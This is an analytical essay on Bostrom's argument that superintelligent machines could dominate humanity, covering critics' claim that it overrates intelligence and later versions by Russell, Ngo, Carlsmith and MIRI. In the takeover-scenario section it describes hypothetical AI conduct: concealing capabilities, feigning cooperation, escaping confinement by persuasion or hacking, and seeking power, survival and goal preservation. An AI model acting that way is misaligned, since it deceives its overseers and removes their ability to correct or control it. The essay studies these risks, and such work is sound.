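# Would superintelligence dominate humanity? Bostrom's argument and the objection that it overrates intelligence

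## Bostrom's claim, the objection to it, and what "dominance" means

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) compares humanity's possible future to the present position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom attributes this to humans' greater general intelligence, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. If engineers build machines with more general intelligence than humans, humanity's fate could come to depend on the machines in the same way. Critics have disputed the comparison ever since, often because they think it overrates intelligence.

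Bostrom has a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience, logic and philosophy. He was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on humanity's long-term prospects, from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. According to his press page, *Media resources and contact information*, he now directs research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which he founded. *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk endorsed it that August, saying that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended it in March 2015, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote the same year that he had read nothing better on the risks of AI. The magazine Issues in Science and Technology, in its review *Machine Smart*, summarized the book's conclusion as advice to be "damn careful" about what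 kind of intelligent machines people build. Other reviewers thought the book exaggerated the dangers. Bostrom had written in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong and that he was not claiming a breakthrough in AI was close.

### The argument and the objection

Bostrom gives the reasoning in prose, first in the preface and again at the start of his sixth chapter. In steps, it has three premises and a conclusion:

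1. Humans dominate the other species on Earth because of their intelligence.
2. Machines could come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
3. The same cause would have the same effect: what greater intelligence did for humans among the animals, it would do for machines among humans.
4. So a superintelligence could gain decisive power over humans.

Premise 1 is a claim about the past. Bostrom calls a slightly larger set of mental faculties the "principal reason" for the human position on Earth, which leaves room for lesser reasons. Premise 2 is a claim about what is possible and gives no date. Premise 3 extends the comparison from animals to machines. Bostrom concludes only that the human record makes it "plausible" that anything much more intelligent than people would be "potentially extremely powerful". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that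 works on the risks of advanced AI, defended him on this point in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, complaining that a reviewer had credited him with the stronger claim that intelligence could bring omnipotence.

The four steps concern power and leave motive aside. A machine might be able to take control of the world but not want to, or might take control and use it well. Bostrom discusses those possibilities in other chapters. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs the whole book as seven premises, from the arrival of superintelligence to the value of spending money on AI safety. The comparison with gorillas bears on only one of them, that some superintelligent agent would be likely to gain the means to do as it pleased, whatever anyone did to stop it. "Likely" is stronger than the "could" in step 4. Bostrom holds the stronger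 view too. He thinks a project in control of the first superintelligence would probably be able to take over the world, but he also bases this on arguments about how fast AI would improve and what skills it would acquire.

Critics reply that the success of a species depends on many traits besides intelligence, such as hardiness, fast reproduction, cooperation and inherited culture, so more intelligence would not necessarily give an animal or a machine more power.

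The point about many traits challenges premise 1, and the point about power challenges premise 3. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) argued that one of the serious flaws in Bostrom's book is the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Neither point challenges premise 2, so a critic can accept that machines will far outthink people and still deny that machines would rule them.

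Because Bostrom calls intelligence the principal reason for human dominance, a critic must do more than find other traits that helped. The critic must show either that another trait was the main cause, or that intelligence had its effect only in combination with things a machine might lack, such as hands or a society to learn from. Showing the second would leave premise 1 largely intact but defeat premise 3, since a cause that depends on other conditions will not have the same effect without them. Even a critic who defeats both premises has only removed a reason to believe the conclusion, not shown it to be false, because a superintelligence might still gain decisive power in a way that has no precedent in the history of animals.

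### Superintelligence, decisive strategic advantage, singleton

Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect of any kind whose mental performance is far above the human level "in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. Bostrom leaves open what the intellect consists of and whether it has conscious experience. A machine could qualify, and so in principle could a very large number of people who worked together far better than any organisation does now. In *Superintelligence*, an earlier short essay with the same title as the book, Bostrom (2009) used a slightly stricter definition, which required a superintelligence to outperform the best human brains by a vast margin in every significant domain.

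A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder, whether a state, a company or a machine, take control of the world. Bostrom's tentative historical example is the United States, which alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. He thinks that in those years it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. In his account, it could have turned the monopoly into lasting control by threatening or carrying out a first strike on any rival's nuclear programme, or by bargaining for a strong international government with a nuclear monopoly of its own. The United States tried a version of the bargain in 1946, but Stalin rejected it and the monopoly lapsed.

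Success by either route would have produced a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code, provided that everyone who followed it also enforced it on everyone else. An ordinary world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which Bostrom counts as a reason to want one of a good type, but he also sees a risk that if a singleton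 goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

A decisive strategic advantage is a position held by an agent, while a singleton is a way the world can be organized, and either can occur without the other. The American nuclear monopoly ended without producing a singleton. Countries could also form a singleton by treaty even if none of them could conquer the rest.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

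The word "intelligence" appears in all three premises, and writers on the subject use it in at least two senses.

Intelligence can mean a general ability to achieve goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses it in roughly this sense, as skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can be as intelligent as any other in this sense whatever its goals are, even if its only aim is to count the grains of sand on an island. Intelligence can also mean a particular set of mental capacities. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom uses the word for a "panoply" of them, which includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning.

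The choice of definition changes the meaning of the argument. If intelligence is the general ability to achieve goals, then an agent with far more of it will, almost by definition, get its way more often, including where humans want something else, and premise 3 is easy to accept. It is only "almost" by definition because a good planner also needs means, and a brilliant prisoner may be unable to escape. But the other premises become harder to defend. Saying that humans come out on top because they are good at getting what they want doesn't identify a trait that anyone could build into a machine. It also becomes harder to tell whether a machine is more intelligent than people, since a system that beats everyone at mathematics might be no better than a child at getting its way in the world.

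Suppose instead that intelligence is a set of capacities such as language, abstract thought and long-range planning. Premise 1 is then an empirical claim about how humans reached their present position, which biologists and anthropologists can test against rival explanations. Premise 2 also becomes easier to check, one capacity at a time. But premise 3 now needs evidence, because more skill with language or abstraction does not by definition bring more power.

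Bostrom sees part of this difficulty. He imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and says nobody would have any idea what it could do. IQ scores are informative only because psychologists know how they correlate with success at school and work, and nobody knows this for a score that high. The AI might be little more than a set of special-purpose methods for solving test questions. So he describes a superintelligence by the tasks at which it would excel, such as strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and technological research, rather than by a score.

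*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* nevertheless argues that Bostrom shifts between meanings of "intelligence". It identifies three in his book: the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can, a quantity measurable along a single dimension, and skill at prediction and planning. It argues that each of his main steps is plausible under one of these meanings and implausible under another, and that no single meaning supports every step. The critique applies this objection to rapid self-improvement and to the idea that a superintelligence could have absurd goals, but the same question arises for the comparison with gorillas. That argument works only if what humans have more of than gorillas is the same thing that machines may come to have more of than humans.

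### Three senses of "dominance"

"Dominance" is at least as ambiguous. It can mean evolutionary success, measured by how long a lineage lasts or by its total mass, range or number of species. It can mean control over other species, the power to decide what happens to them. Or it can mean a decisive strategic advantage.

On many measures of evolutionary success, humans rank far from the top. In estimating the computing power needed to replay evolution, Bostrom puts the number of prokaryotes (bacteria and other single-celled organisms without a nucleus) alive today at 4 to 6 × 10³⁰, alongside about 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ humans. That makes more than 10²⁰ prokaryotes and about a billion insects for every person. Insects also outweigh other animals on land, and ants alone make up perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the total weight of land animals. Bacteria have reached these numbers without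 a brain, and a fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of the human number.

Bostrom also does not think that natural selection favours intelligence in general. Cleverer animals may need more energy and take longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour. Where life is very dangerous, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from a greater capacity to learn.

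Control over other species gives a different ranking. People clear or protect the forests where gorillas live, and hunt gorillas or ban the hunting, while gorillas have no comparable control over people. Bacteria can kill enormous numbers of humans, but they cannot choose whether to do so. Human control also has limits, since people could wipe out gorillas but not bacteria, and would not survive without bacteria. Still, it extends far beyond a few large mammals. Bostrom cites an estimate that humans appropriate 24 per cent of the net primary production of the planet's ecosystems, which is the organic matter that plants and similar organisms produce beyond what they use for their own energy.

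Humans have this control although nobody has a decisive strategic advantage. No person, company or state is in a position to take over the world, and Bostrom himself observes that humanity is not at present a singleton. Loggers, poachers, park rangers and governments determine what happens to gorillas, though they have no common plan and often work against one another. One species can therefore control what happens to another even when no one controls the world. Similarly, bacteria can outnumber all other living things without having any control over them.

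The two sides do not always use "dominance" in the same sense. Bostrom's premise 1 is about control over other species, and the preface's claim that human fate would depend on the machines is about the same kind of control. He can accept every figure about bacteria and insects without giving up the premise, and a critic who cites these figures against him has to explain what they imply about control. In his later chapters, though, Bostrom describes a single agent that takes over the world and keeps rivals from emerging. Humans have never had that kind of dominance, even over gorillas. Billions of people hold power over gorillas jointly, so Bostrom needs reasons why the machines' power would end up with one of them.

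## Bostrom's 2014 case for a decisive advantage

In chapters 3 to 7 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a single machine could take over the world. Chapters 4 and 5 concern how quickly a machine could pass from human level to superintelligence, and whether the leading project would leave its competitors far behind. Chapters 3, 6 and 7 describe what a superintelligence would be like, what it could do and what it would probably want, and they contain most of his reasons for thinking that intelligence would give a machine power.

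### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A *speed superintelligence* could do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example (p. 53) is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation that works as the original human brain does. Running ten thousand times faster than the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The physical world would seem almost motionless to such a mind, so Bostrom expects it to work mostly with digital objects, or with microscopic tools, which can move faster than large ones.

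A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of this, and they do well on problems that people can split into parts and solve separately. On page 56 Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion has the talent of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 such people alive at once, and its science advances very quickly.

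Discoveries might not multiply along with the geniuses. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, one reader reported a count of significant advances per scientist, which had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen by about as much. The reader blamed poor organisation, while others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The count was informal and the reader had not put it online, but either explanation would make MegaEarth less impressive than one would expect from its population. Bostrom allows for the organisational problem, since he says a collective can improve through better organisation as well as through more or better members.

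A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom finds this form hard to describe because nobody has met a mind qualitatively better than a human one, so he compares people with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of these animals can use complex language or plan far ahead. Even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the abilities these animals lack, in highly developed form. Neither processing power nor numbers can therefore fully explain the difference, and Bostrom attributes much of it to the design of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above humans as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

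He also points to people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune although their minds are otherwise normal. Evidently some talents need special circuitry and do not come with general intelligence, so there may be useful talents that no human has ever had. On page 57 Bostrom suggests that a new set of mental abilities as valuable as complex language would make humans superintelligent.

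The three forms are good at different things. A fast mind does best on long chains of steps that must happen in order, and a collective does best on work that divides easily. Bostrom suspects that only a better kind of mind could solve certain problems, much as an office building full of hack writers might never produce *In Search of Lost Time*. But he distinguishes *direct reach*, which is what a system can do itself, from *indirect reach*, which includes whatever it could do after building something more capable. Any of the three forms could in time create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. Humans share it too if they can eventually build a superintelligence of any kind, though they would take much longer.

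### The advantages of digital minds

On pages 59 to 61, Bostrom lists reasons machines could far surpass human brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of 2014 ran at around 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. A brain can therefore take only about a hundred consecutive steps each second. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things in parallel, but many of the most useful algorithms are hard to split up this way.

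Signals also travel slowly in brains, at 120 metres per second or less, against 300 million metres per second for light between processors. A brain must therefore be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres for a signal to cross it and return within ten milliseconds, while an electronic system could meet the same requirement at the size of a dwarf planet. The skull and the body's energy supply also limit the human brain to somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas an operator can fill a warehouse with computers and then connect another. People can keep only four or five items in mind at a time, they tire after a few hours, and their brains start to decay after a few decades.

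In an endnote on page 270, which MIRI quotes in its defence of the book, Bostrom concludes that a mind at least a million times faster than a human brain is physically possible. He bases this on the speeds of signals and components and on the energy that synapses waste. These figures describe only the parts, and somebody would still have to find programs that use those parts well enough to produce a fast mind. Bostrom also notes that in 2014 the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers, although the largest supercomputers had reached the range of plausible estimates for a brain.

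The software advantages need no exotic hardware:

- *Editing.* Researchers can change a program and see what happens, which is far harder with a living brain.
- *Copying.* A program can fill all the available hardware with exact copies of itself, each with the full abilities of the original. A human child starts out helpless and knows nothing of what its parents learned.
- *Shared goals.* A group of copies with a single aim, which Bostrom calls a "copy clan", would avoid the conflicts of interest that make human organisations inefficient.
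- *Shared memory.* Digital minds could exchange skills as data files, provided that they stored knowledge in compatible formats. Bostrom doubts that early brain emulations could do this.
- *New modules.* People see effortlessly because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. A machine could have equally specialised machinery for engineering or business strategy, where humans have to rely on slow general reasoning.

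*Superintelligence 5* says that some of these would transform the world on their own, and gives the example of a society that could cheaply copy people with their skills intact. Such a society could be far more productive than ours without any mind above the human level.

Shared goals best explain why power might end up with one agent. On page 89 Bostrom describes a hundred conspirators who could seize power. Sixty of them could take it and shut out the other forty. Then thirty-five of the sixty could shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Each of the hundred has a reason to leave the existing rules in place, because anyone who helps break them may be shut out next. A single unified AI agent does not have this problem. A copy clan would not have it either, but only because Bostrom defines a clan as sharing a goal. The argument does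 not cover copies whose goals drift apart as they do different work.

### The six cognitive superpowers

In Chapter 6, Bostrom considers what a superintelligence could accomplish. He lists six tasks that matter for gaining power and says that a system has the corresponding *superpower* if it is good enough at one of them. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's post on this chapter, explains that this requires abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers.

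| Superpower | Skills involved | What it would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving cognition | Higher intelligence for the system itself |
| Strategizing | Forecasting, planning, setting priorities | Success at distant goals, even against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states and organisations |
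| Hacking | Finding and using security flaws | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure and military robots, escape from confinement |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technology | Military force, surveillance, automated colonization of space |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work of commercial value | Wealth, and with it influence, services and hardware |

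A machine need not start with all of these. Bostrom accepts that an early AI might, like present-day computers, be good at calculation and poor at reading people. But he argues that a system that excelled at intelligence amplification could build whatever abilities it lacked, including empathy and political skill. A system that excelled at strategizing might instead gain them by getting human programmers to choose it as the one to improve.

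The argument is weaker for the remaining superpowers, and Bostrom says on page 93 that he does not know whether a machine could have some of the six for a significant time without getting the rest. A very large collective of humanlike minds might be extremely productive but bad at strategy. A specialised engineering AI might design revolutionary machines and do little else. But it would have to understand what its users wanted, predict how a design would behave outside simulation, and obtain materials, which might require broad intelligence. Bostrom thinks building a machine with even one superpower would probably require solving the problem of general AI.

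*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* disputes the step from one skill to the others. It argues that if intelligence means skill at prediction and planning, a machine could have a great deal of it and still be unable to use language well, do scientific research or manipulate people, because planning helps with those activities but is not enough for them. If intelligence means the ability to do nearly everything that human minds do, the superpowers follow easily, but then there is no single thing for the machine to increase. A commenter on the critique replied that an AI could improve itself along several dimensions at once. That answers the point about a single quantity, but it does not show that progress on one dimension would bring progress on the others. Bostrom's argument from intelligence amplification needs the system to be good at improving abilities quite unlike its own.

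Bostrom does not claim that intelligence is a single quantity. In an endnote on page 273, which MIRI quotes against Davis's review, he says that one could represent a mind's abilities as a surface in a space of many dimensions. In chapter 4, he treats intelligence as one number to simplify his equations for its growth, which he says are for illustration only. He also says that knowing an AI had an IQ of 6,455 would not tell us what it could do. He thinks a better test would not help much, since a superhuman score on any test would leave open what the machine could achieve outside the test.

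Bostrom nevertheless suggests on page 93 that the gap between a superintelligent AI and people would be more like the gap between an average person and a beetle or a worm than the gap between a scientific genius and an average person. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, traces a related idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. These comparisons treat minds as if they stood on one scale. They can be read as saying that a superintelligence would be far ahead on every dimension that matters, but Bostrom's list of advantages does not support such a strong claim. The list shows that machines could be much faster and more numerous than people, but not how much better they would be at, say, judging what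 a foreign government will do.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from wisdom. An agent with the superpowers would not necessarily use them well, even for its own purposes. He describes an organisation that can run almost any business and invent almost any technology, and so counts as superintelligent, but fails to guard against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future (p. 55). It grows explosively for a short time and then collapses.

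### The takeover scenario

Bostrom next supposes that a machine superintelligence with no equals wants to seize power, and on pages 95 to 97 he sketches how it might succeed.

In the *pre-criticality* phase, researchers build a seed AI, which can improve its own intelligence but at first depends on human programmers for most of the work. The *recursive self-improvement* phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. Every improvement makes it a better designer, so its abilities climb steeply until it has all six superpowers. During *covert preparation*, it makes a long-term plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be cooperative. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it talks or hacks its way out, and then it gathers computing power and money. The *overt implementation* phase begins when the AI is strong enough to pursue its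 goals openly. It might start by attacking humanity to remove any opposition. Even if it had nothing to fear from people, its construction projects might kill them by destroying the places where they live.

Because a program has no body, the scenario has to explain how it could affect the physical world. Bostrom suggests that the AI might take over robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to act for it, or earn money and pay for services. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the argument, states in its version of chapter 6 that a seed superintelligence could take control of everything on Earth, including people, because it would have both the cognitive and the physical means. The advantages of digital minds are evidence for the cognitive means. The physical means depend at first on machines that people have built and work that people are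 willing to do, so the AI would rely on the human economy until it could replace it.

Bostrom warns against taking the details of his scenario seriously, since nobody can know them in advance. He also argues that the AI would not choose a plan so poor that present-day humans could see why it must fail. This rules out many science-fiction plots in which the heroes exploit an obvious weakness. It also makes the scenario hard to criticise, because if a critic finds a flaw in one route to power, a defender can reply that a superintelligence would choose a better one. But a superintelligence can only choose among the plans available, and the argument doesn't show whether any of them would succeed against the whole of humanity.

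On page 95, Bostrom writes that the machine "could" assert itself against both the project that built it and everyone else, not that it would certainly succeed. He also thinks an AI would have fewer reasons than a human government to leave such an advantage unused. The United States could not have exploited its nuclear monopoly without enormous moral, political and human harm, but a power with good enough technology might disarm its rivals without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm.

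### What an unopposed agent could do

Bostrom thinks an agent with no opponents would need surprisingly little ability to gain control of vast resources. He calls the level it would need the *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*. In *Superintelligence 8*'s summary, a set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if and only if a wise singleton with those capabilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" here means patient and alert to existential risks, and the singleton must be internally coordinated and have no opponents. It could therefore spend thousands of years developing whatever technology it lacked. The threshold seems low. Human intelligence already exceeds it, and so would some sets of skills that were strong in only a few narrow areas.

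Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy within reach of a civilisation that colonized space could support at least about 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to run 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. Humanity is intelligent enough to use these resources, but it is not on course to do so because it is divided and often impatient. By Bostrom's account, commanding the resources of many galaxies therefore depends less on being brilliant than on being patient, united and unopposed. Great intelligence matters to his case mainly at an earlier stage, when the agent still has rivals to overcome, and the threshold does not cover how it would overcome them.

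Bostrom expects a wide range of agents to want such resources, whatever their final goals. He thinks a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, a view that chapter 7 calls the *orthogonality thesis*. Its behaviour would still be partly predictable, because under his *instrumental convergence thesis* agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. Nearly any agent is more likely to get what it wants if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and an AI that wanted to build monuments would both have a use for more energy, materials and computers. For the same reason, as MIRI points out, Bostrom expects a self-improving AI to learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting, other things being equal. An AI could come into conflict with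 people without hating them or enjoying power, simply because it had a use for the land and energy they depend on. The thesis describes a tendency and has exceptions, since an agent with a small goal that it could achieve with few resources would gain little from acquiring more.

### How much depends on the comparison with apes

Bostrom opens the preface by comparing humans with apes, and he returns to the comparison in chapters 1, 3 and 6. In chapter 1 he says that "relatively minor changes" in the size and organisation of the brain let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and build up knowledge over generations. These abilities led to better technology, larger populations and faster growth. In early prehistory, humanity's productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries,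 and today the world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes. Bostrom puts little weight on growth curves as a guide to the future, but on page 59 he argues that if such small changes in the brain had such large effects, the far greater changes possible in machines will probably have even larger ones.

So the comparison with apes supports the claims that intelligence brings power and that a little more intelligence can bring a great deal more power. Much of the rest of Bostrom's argument does not depend on either claim. The speeds of neurons and processors are matters of physics and engineering, and anyone can copy a program. The argument about resources concerns what is useful for achieving goals, so it applies to any competent planner. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) quotes a passage in which Alan Turing predicts much the same outcome without mentioning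 apes. He thought that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Without the apes, though, Bostrom would lose his main real example of one kind of mind gaining control over others by thinking better. He would have to show separately that each superpower would achieve what he says it would. Human examples could help, since criminals already steal money by hacking and companies with better technology often beat their competitors. But these people work through bodies, legal rights and institutions, and their successes have never made any of them stronger than everyone else combined. Quality superintelligence would lose the most support, because the gap between humans and other animals is the best evidence that minds can differ in kind and that the difference can matter this much. Speed and collective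 superintelligence would lose less, since they multiply abilities that people already have.

Bostrom explains the human case on page 91 by saying that greater intelligence lets humans transmit culture more efficiently, so that knowledge and technology accumulate. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* asked why general intelligence should be the decisive factor, since the cause might be improvements specific to storing and communicating information. Machines could also have an advantage in storing and communicating information. On page 61 Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI program that synchronise their databases periodically, so that each copy knows everything that any of them learned in the previous hour. If accumulated knowledge made humans powerful, the danger from such a population would come more from the copies' ability to learn from one another than from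 the intelligence of each copy.

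## How defenders have restated the argument since 2014

Later writers who share Bostrom's worry have mostly kept the comparison with apes as an illustration and tried to give the argument a stronger basis. Several replace "intelligence" with particular abilities that would give a machine power. One argues instead that competition will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. These changes make the argument less vulnerable to the objection that it overrates intelligence, but they tend to move the difficulty to another premise.

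### The gorilla problem and the second species

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the comparison the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote his formulation, which asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell poses this as a question, but the name implies that human intelligence put gorillas at our mercy, so critics who think something else did can raise the same objection against him as against Bostrom. Boudry and Friederich do not raise it, and attribute human dominance to intelligence, above all the collective intelligence of organised groups, since people are not especially strong, fast or sturdy.

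A year later the AI researcher Richard Ngo made what he called the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Ngo adds a step between intelligence and control. Intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which give them more control over the world than any other species has. He expects AI systems to become better than people at the kinds of tasks that keep people in control. If the systems did not want to obey, humanity might be only the second most powerful species on Earth.

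Ngo can accept that organisation and technology made humans powerful, because he expects machines to surpass people at those too. But the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* defines greater intelligence as being much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world. A system could understand a society very well without being able to organise one, so Ngo needs a further reason to think that better understanding would lead to better coordination. He treats motive separately, with the premises that AIs will pursue large, long-term goals and that these goals will by default conflict with what people want.

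### Carlsmith's tasks that bring power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the case in much more detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk. He cites Russell, Ngo and Bostrom among those who argue from humanity's position over other species, and Bostrom had used the comparison again in 2015. In Carlsmith's summary, chimpanzees would be wise to take care before building humans, and people should take the same care before building anything more intelligent than themselves.

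Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled what happens to mice. One can also dispute whether intelligence best explains human control over other species. In a footnote, he adds that a single person with no tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

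Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but do not control them, which suggests that a large lead in intelligence is not enough for control. This is a problem for Bostrom's third premise, that greater intelligence would do for machines what it did for humans. A defender could reply that control begins only above a threshold, such as the ability to build up technology over generations, which humans have crossed and chimpanzees have not. But because people are already above that threshold, the defender would need separate evidence that machines even further above it could control people.

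Carlsmith thinks another difference matters more. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and train AI. He leaves open whether that control will be good enough. This point is about whether people could make powerful machines safe, so it would still apply if intelligence brought as much power as Bostrom believes.

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" only as a label for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and says that little depends on the word. He explicitly does not mean a general ability to achieve objectives. When he sets out his main argument he drops the term and describes a system with three properties:

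- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.
- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Its models are good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks this awareness, because it models only the board.

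A system can have all three without being a superintelligence. It need not surpass people in every domain, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately sets a low threshold, and accepts that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. He then estimates the probability of six premises about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

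| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
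| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith calls the figures unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

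None of Carlsmith's six premises is about how humans came to dominate other animals, so a critic who shows that hardiness or cooperation mattered more than brains in human history has not refuted any of them. Carlsmith also picked the abilities in question for the power they bring, so the critic cannot object that they bring none. The critic can still deny that machines will become that good at strategy or persuasion, or that anyone will want machines that plan for themselves. Much of the dispute therefore moves from what intelligence does to whether people will build such systems.

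Carlsmith sees reasons why advanced AI systems might not plan or have strategic awareness. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require either, and an economy could run on specialised tools that have neither. But many valuable tasks do seem to require both. Developers might also find that their most efficient methods produce systems that plan, or that the ability to plan appears as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated.

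To show why people might use such systems despite the danger, Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning political strategies. They would help if people gave them the right incentives, but in some circumstances they would seize power. During a pandemic, governments would find it very hard not to use them. A politician or company that refused their help would lose to a rival that accepted it. The chimpanzees' intelligence would bring them influence because people wanted what they could produce, which is not how humans gained power over gorillas.

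Carlsmith's fifth premise depends on how much power these abilities bring. He does not assume that systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, could go on to disempower everybody. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still be no match for the best human organisations, especially if they have trustworthy AI of their own. What it could achieve by hacking depends on the defences of the time, and research can require laboratories and slow physical experiments. Someone who thinks Bostrom overrates intelligence can accept the first four premises and give the fifth a much lower probability than Carlsmith's 40 per cent.

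Carlsmith also drops Bostrom's assumption that one agent ends up in charge. Many competing AI systems could together leave people powerless, much as humans jointly hold power over apes. This version therefore fits the comparison with apes better than Bostrom's takeover does.

In a later series of essays, "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", Carlsmith calls the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk, though "very far from airtight logic". In his two-line version, the premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species "more powerful than humans", and the conclusion is that this is scary. This version cannot help settle whether intelligence brings power, because AGIs' greater power is already part of the premise.

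### MIRI's case that machines would go far beyond people

MIRI, which had defended Bostrom against Davis, reaches a much more confident conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI state theirs in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject written independently of the book in the same year, puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

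MIRI defines a superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". By this definition, a superintelligence has better means of gaining power than people do. A critic who accepts that a machine is superintelligent in this sense can't then object that it might be intelligent but weak. So the argument depends heavily on whether AI progress will produce such a machine.

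MIRI expects AI to surpass the human level because it sees nothing special about that level. Within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and no records of human play, and after three days it surpassed every human player. MIRI also repeats Bostrom's points about hardware and self-improvement, and adds that the birth canal limited how far evolution could enlarge the human brain.

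The example of Go is good evidence that machines can exceed human skill, but weaker evidence about economic or military capacity. AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go settle who has won. A system trying to predict how a foreign government would respond to a threat could not test the threat repeatedly. Go players also begin with equal resources, while a machine competing with humanity would begin with whatever money, equipment and access people had given it. Carlsmith similarly says that a system's ability to acquire money depends on its starting position and its competition as well as its skill.

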